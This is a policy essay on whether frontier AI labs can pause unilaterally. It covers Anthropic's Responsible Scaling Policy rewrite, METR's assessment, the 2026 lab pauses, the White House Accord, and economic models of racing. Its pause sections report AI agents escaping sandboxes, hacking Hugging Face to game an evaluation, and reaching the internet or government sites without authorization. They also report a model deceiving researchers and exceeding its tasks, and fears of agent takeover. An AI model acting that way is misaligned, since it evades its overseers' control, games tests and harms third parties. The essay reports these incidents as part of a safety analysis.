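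Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left in April after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign its exit agreement. In May, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo's shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI withdrew the terms after the report, and Altman said he was embarrassed by them. In July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. It now promises not to use such clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns.

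Those terms make it hard to learn much from the silence of people who left OpenAI earlier. The people who spoke up are also a skewed sample, since staff who win arguments about safety tend to stay and have less reason to speak up. OpenAI might have behaved worse without its safety staff. But the public record contains several cases of safety staff losing these arguments and very few of them winning a change that cost the company money.

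### Staying out of the market

In June 2024 Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). It would have "one goal and one product," a safe superintelligence, and would sell nothing until it was built. The founders reasoned that a lab without products has no release schedule or quarterly sales to protect, so commercial pressure can't weaken its safety work.

SSI's restraint applied to selling, not building, since it also said it would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. It still had investors, who valued it at $32 billion by April 2025. Gross left for Meta that summer, after Meta had tried to buy SSI.

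In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever sounded less sure of going straight to superintelligence. He said that development might take a long time, and that there was value in having the best AI in public view because people find it hard to imagine a powerful system from a description. He would release it gradually even on the direct route. He also expected rival companies to worry more about safety and cooperate more once AI *felt* powerful. That brings him close to Anthropic's view that a lab shapes norms by showing people real systems.

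SSI had no product at the end of 2025, and in late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. SSI has shown that investors will fund a lab for some time without sales, so a safety-focused lab is not simply forced to compete on products. But its absence from the market has not visibly slowed other labs, and it had published very little that outsiders could use to judge whether its safety work was ahead of its capabilities.

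### What each lab says it will do if a rival is careless

The labs that stayed in the market added provisions about competitors to their safety policies. In its first RSP, Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, made this condition easier to meet. Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and lobby the US government for regulation.

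OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones, but it set no test for deciding this and no duty to announce it.

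OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding, mainly because the last one requires it to stay more protective than its rival. Even so, that condition lets the least careful company determine how far the others may lower their protections. All three clauses also let the lab that wants relief judge how dangerous its competitor is. Campos made this objection to METR's competitor clause in 2023, and by 2025 it applied to the three leading developers.

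### Anthropic drops the conditional pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026, and the new version has no such commitment.

Anthropic now gives the replacement argument as the basis for its policy. In 2023 it promised to judge each model as if other companies' models did not exist. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues instead that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without any, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but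 looked likely enough to prepare for, and it dropped the 2023 promise before ever having to pause because of it.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons why the old approach no longer worked: ambiguous thresholds, an unfavorable political climate, and safeguards that no company can build alone.

The evidence was most ambiguous in biology. Claude passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. This is a problem for anyone relying on tripwires, but Anthropic had already dealt with it once by switching on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, a burden it called reasonable. It complained instead that uncertain evidence had not persuaded anyone else to act.

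Anthropic observed that governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that safety had gained little traction in Washington. A reader quoted by Mowshowitz replied that political will does not come from nowhere, and that Amodei had spent years telling people a pause was not worth considering. Williams and Freund make a milder version of the point in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which presents their own views and was published by the research organization GovAI. They argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should have been lobbying harder for strong rules. Amodei did propose much stronger legislation that November.

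The research organization RAND grades security against the theft of model weights on five levels. It describes the top level, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible," and likely to need help from national security agencies. That is an excellent reason not to promise top-level security, but a much weaker reason to drop the promise to stop without it, because a company can stop on its own. The case against stopping rests on the argument about rivals, so the difficulty of security justifies dropping the promise only if that argument holds.

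Anthropic now divides its safeguards into two lists. The first covers what it plans to do regardless of what others do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second covers what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low, and Anthropic says of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The lists differ most on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI check the logs, assess its models' alignment and publish the findings. Under the industry list, developers would need a strong argument that neither top-tier states nor malicious insiders could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one.

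To make up for the lost commitment, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October 2026 it met one goal nearly three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its bioweapons safeguards.

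Anthropic could point to one clear success for its Race to the Top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that now have one. California, New York and the European Union have drawn on the idea in their rules. This is better evidence for the strategy than Amodei's hiring story. But the other companies adopted the practice of publishing a framework without the willingness to pause alone, which Anthropic has now given up too.

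### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Appendix A of the new policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
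| Careful competitors | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
| A better safeguard elsewhere | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

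Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July and apparently still the latest version in early December, gives two ways the company can meet the research threshold. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice both the rate it would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. For the second, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computation and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain, a doubled year brings about an 81-fold gain.

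METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, after eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or 1.4 times as fast with models from all developers included. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, though most of the researchers involved,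 at METR and at Anthropic, leaned against that.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because that evidence "could accelerate other AI developers." Competition had already weakened Anthropic's promise to pause, and it also limited the transparency Anthropic had offered to replace that promise.

Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the filings. The declaration is based on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on any current model. A day earlier, the company had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means or when it expects them.

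The "in the lead" promise obliges Anthropic to delay only if it has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that nobody else will have such a model soon. The text doesn't settle whether expecting a model to meet the threshold is enough for the first condition. Anthropic almost certainly doesn't meet the second. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* recorded that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the same month that Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

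The index is an imperfect guide because it scores released models on general tasks, so it might not show that a lab was well ahead in automating its own research. But Anthropic promised to delay only if there was clear evidence that it had a lead, so the promise doesn't require a delay when the evidence is unclear. Even if the evidence were clear, the obligation would end once Anthropic no longer believed its lead was significant, and a delay would tend to shrink that lead.

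The "careful competitors" promise requires strong evidence that every competitor at that level is careful, so a single careless one voids it. Together, the two promises bind Anthropic only when it is alone at the front or when everyone beside it is careful. Anthropic has not promised to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case the replacement argument was about. OpenAI's Charter had the same gap.

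Anthropic can still choose to stop. In April it added a sentence saying it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

### Is an honest weaker promise better?

Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast."

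Anthropic's staff had helped create that impression. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Thomas, who supports the new version, wrote that he felt something like grief for the spirit of the original. He also wrote that he and his colleagues had shown poor judgment in presenting the commitments as ironclad.

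Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They think Anthropic had three options if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind, formally keep the promise but use the competitor clause, or openly drop the promise and publish more about the risks. The second option would tempt it to play down how much risk its own models added. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also accept Anthropic's point that a company has a reason not to admit it has crossed a threshold when crossing it would trigger a pause.

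The events of November give that point some support. Anthropic declared its most serious threshold met based on a forecast, and it might have been slower to do so if the declaration had required it to halt training. But without a pause, the declaration was also a weaker warning. Williams and Freund had warned that a pause would be a credible signal of danger and could spur others to act, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while justifying deployment would not get the same reaction. They also worry that companies that copied the first RSP will copy the retreat but leave out the risk reports.

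Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but he doesn't think this releases Anthropic from what it owed the people who relied on its commitments. He thinks breaking them makes it harder for labs and governments to trust one another in future agreements. He also thinks the change is larger than Karnofsky allows. The old clause let Anthropic relax its requirements if someone else was already creating the danger, while under the new policy Anthropic is willing to reach a dangerous threshold first. The policy's text supports his reading, since Anthropic need not wait for a rival to cross the threshold and has no duty to delay if its lead is inconclusive.

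He now treats everything in the policy as a statement of intent, and expects Anthropic to keep releasing models unless the danger is obvious. But he has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period in a way that really hurts the company.

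## Labs hold back in practice, June to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in the second half of 2026, while people across the industry said that no lab could reasonably slow down alone. None of these steps has yet come close to the long, painful pause that Mowshowitz said would change his mind.

### The calls for a joint slowdown

On June 4, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers worldwide pause together, which no other leading lab had yet asked for outright, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Fudan University noted in a summary that the proposal came with strict limits.

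In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one lab from slowing by itself. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that two things had persuaded him of the need to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI had revealed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of more capable but no better aligned agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause had made little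 sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to every lab, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own, which helps outsiders verify a slowdown but doesn't cause one. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*.

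### OpenAI stops training twice

By then OpenAI had already paused frontier training once. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had done so and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment used for testing. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the pause. OpenAI kept releasing models, including GPT-6 Astra in early September. It gave no clear end date for the pause, but it must have restarted at least some training by mid-September, because it stopped again at that point.

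In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) attributes the second pause to an internal model that bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorization (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Training of the most advanced models would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." That same week, OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

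On September 28 OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. Ray (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release the model, while the Associated Press called the decision a delay. Customers had GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

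This is the best example so far of the care that Amodei says makes an AI developer worth having. OpenAI tested a model, disliked what it found and gave up a planned launch. But it lost about two months at most, and it had other new models to sell in the meantime.

Anthropic kept going while OpenAI stopped training. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October as before, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. No other rival is known to have stopped training alongside OpenAI. This fits the replacement argument, since OpenAI's restraint did not visibly slow its closest competitor. But OpenAI wasn't replaced, and it was level with Anthropic again in November, so a lab can apparently stop for a few weeks and keep its place. A longer stop might go differently, and OpenAI never left the market, so rivals had no gap to fill.

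### An accord without a speed limit

On September 29, the day after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement. Each company is supposed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that its internal controls work, hire an independent auditor and give an independent board committee oversight of the results.

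The Accord sets no speed limit and no penalties, as the economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but such a law would still let each lab develop as fast as it liked. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

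### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The passage on the delay, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, is about training, although Eadicicco reported the news as a pause in releases. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. Unlike OpenAI, it was not reacting to an incident. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

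Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between finishing training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a similar but longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The aim is to stop AI from building its own successors faster than people can check them.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is unimpressed by Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay because the company's other research and sales continue during it. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model suggests that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait looks more useful. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay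 full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians of very wide distributions, but they suggest that slowing the feedback from one model to the next matters more than delaying the start of a training run.

It is too early to say how rivals will respond. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but Lotz reported no matching delay.

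### When would a profit-seeking lab pause?

Economists have tried to work out what rivals would do if one lab slowed down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman began this line of work with *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, each team chooses once how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the value of finishing first can push every team to take less care than it otherwise would.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that react to each other and care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capabilities, from a full stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate below full speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

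Whether they hold back depends on the size of that risk. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. Compared with keeping level with safety, racing adds 1 − g units of progress per unit of time. The equilibria then fall into three ranges:

- If the effective risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. That is what each gains when both speed up, and it outweighs the danger.
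- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. The firms would do better by pacing together, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless loses by slowing down.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable. The leader gains from slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective risk, 0.9, falls between them. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The leader does better to slow if the rival will also slow once it has caught up. In this middle range, the replacement argument is partly self-fulfilling, because it holds when labs expect their rivals to race. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for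 safety to catch up.

Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. If a rival can see a firm's progress only when the firm deploys a model, L months after developing it, the firm can race unnoticed for L months and build a lead of L(1 − g). With a six-month lag and safety advancing at half speed, that lead is three months of full-speed progress. In part of the middle range, pacing is sustainable only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators such as METR as a remedy, which makes Amodei's first step more valuable than it looks. But evaluators can help rivals trust each other only if they can report what they find, and Anthropic removed much of METR's most informative evidence to avoid helping its competitors.

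### What one lab's restraint is worth

Gan uses a numerical model to compare restraint by one lab with a rule for everyone. In the model, three labs divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. It covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab wants to avoid a catastrophe, which would wipe out all three, but also wants the commercial prize for leading. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

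If all three labs race, each puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan then makes one lab slow down and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if a rule held all three to the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
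| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% (almost stopped) | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When one lab almost stops, its rivals slow down a little and the risk falls by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. The rule lengthens the period to 69 months, which gives safety research time to build up.

Most of the 18-point drop in risk comes from the one lab's own slowdown. Each lab causes a third of the total hazard in the model, so a lab that almost stops removes nearly all of its third. By Gan's formula, the risk would fall to about 61% even if the other two labs kept racing at 50%. Their slowdown adds only about four points, and it isn't guaranteed. If one lab makes only a small cut, rivals may speed up when the prize is small compared with what each lab stands to lose.

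The figures are illustrative. Gan took four of the inputs, including the 75% and the 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and assumed or fitted the rest. When he starts from 25% instead, the common rule cuts the risk to about 4%.

A bigger limitation for this dispute is that the model treats all the labs as equally careful. Each spends 5% of its computing power on safety and causes the same danger at the same speed. When one stops, no new lab enters or takes over its staff and customers. The model therefore cannot test the premise that worse labs replace a careful one. A lab's exit would remove much less risk if it had been causing much less than a third of the danger, and the risk could rise if a reckless newcomer took its place.

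Gan also estimates that if the Accord's audits pushed every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the labs would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

### Would a shutdown be a believable signal?

In Gan's account, labs respond only to incentives, but advocates of a unilateral pause hope it would change minds. A lab gives up very little by issuing warnings, and skeptics can dismiss them as hype or a bid for regulatory capture. A lab that shut down its frontier work would give up revenue and perhaps its position, which makes little sense unless it believes its own warnings. Politicians, rival labs and the public would then have a reason to take the danger seriously. Williams and Freund similarly called a pause a credible signal of danger. Lifland argues that an American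 pause would likewise show China that the United States was serious about a deal.

One reply is that the lab bears the full loss whether or not anyone responds. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, slowing down benefits a firm only if its rival slows too, and a firm cannot bring that about just by slowing first. Outsiders may also misread the signal, taking a shutdown for a technical failure, a shortage of money or a publicity stunt. Once a lab has stopped, it has a strong incentive to accept the easiest fix that lets it restart. Irving's version of the pause limits the loss because the lab resumes if nobody follows, but a pause that sacrifices less is also a weaker signal.

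The restraints of 2026 barely test the argument, because none of them clearly hurt the lab that held back. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, eleven days after the company's stock market debut. One day's price can move for many reasons, but investors did not treat the delay as a sacrifice. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes doesn't.

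### How far behind is China?

The risk of China taking the lead is a weak reason for any single American lab to refuse a short pause, although it is the most common objection to slowing down. By Amodei's estimate, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. An American lab that paused for four months would therefore lose ground to other American labs first. The country's lead over China would hardly change, because those other labs would still be at the front.

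Chinese competition is a much better reason to worry about *all* the American labs stopping. If they did, and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the Chinese would catch up in six to twelve months. A joint pause of six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Chinese progress might also slow if it depends partly on American research, but it would be unwise to count on that.

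Amodei wants to pace development without losing the lead to authoritarian states. He would keep the export controls on chips while the United States pursues coordination with China on safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but he estimates that the American lead is shorter than that. The United States would therefore need either a wider lead or a deal with China.

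Lifland thinks domestic action needs an international agreement, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than a domestic effort could provide. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. In *How to pace the US frontier*, his colleagues at the AI Futures Project accept that it may make sense to regulate domestically before reaching an international agreement.

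Mowshowitz's case against racing doesn't depend on China. He argues that Anthropic's race to the top also draws other labs into a race to superintelligence, and that even the safety practices at "the top" are woefully inadequate. If he is right, building superintelligence before China does would not make it safe under those practices. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In that case, restraint could be in both governments' interests if the danger were great enough, though at intermediate levels of danger each would have to be able to see what the other was building.
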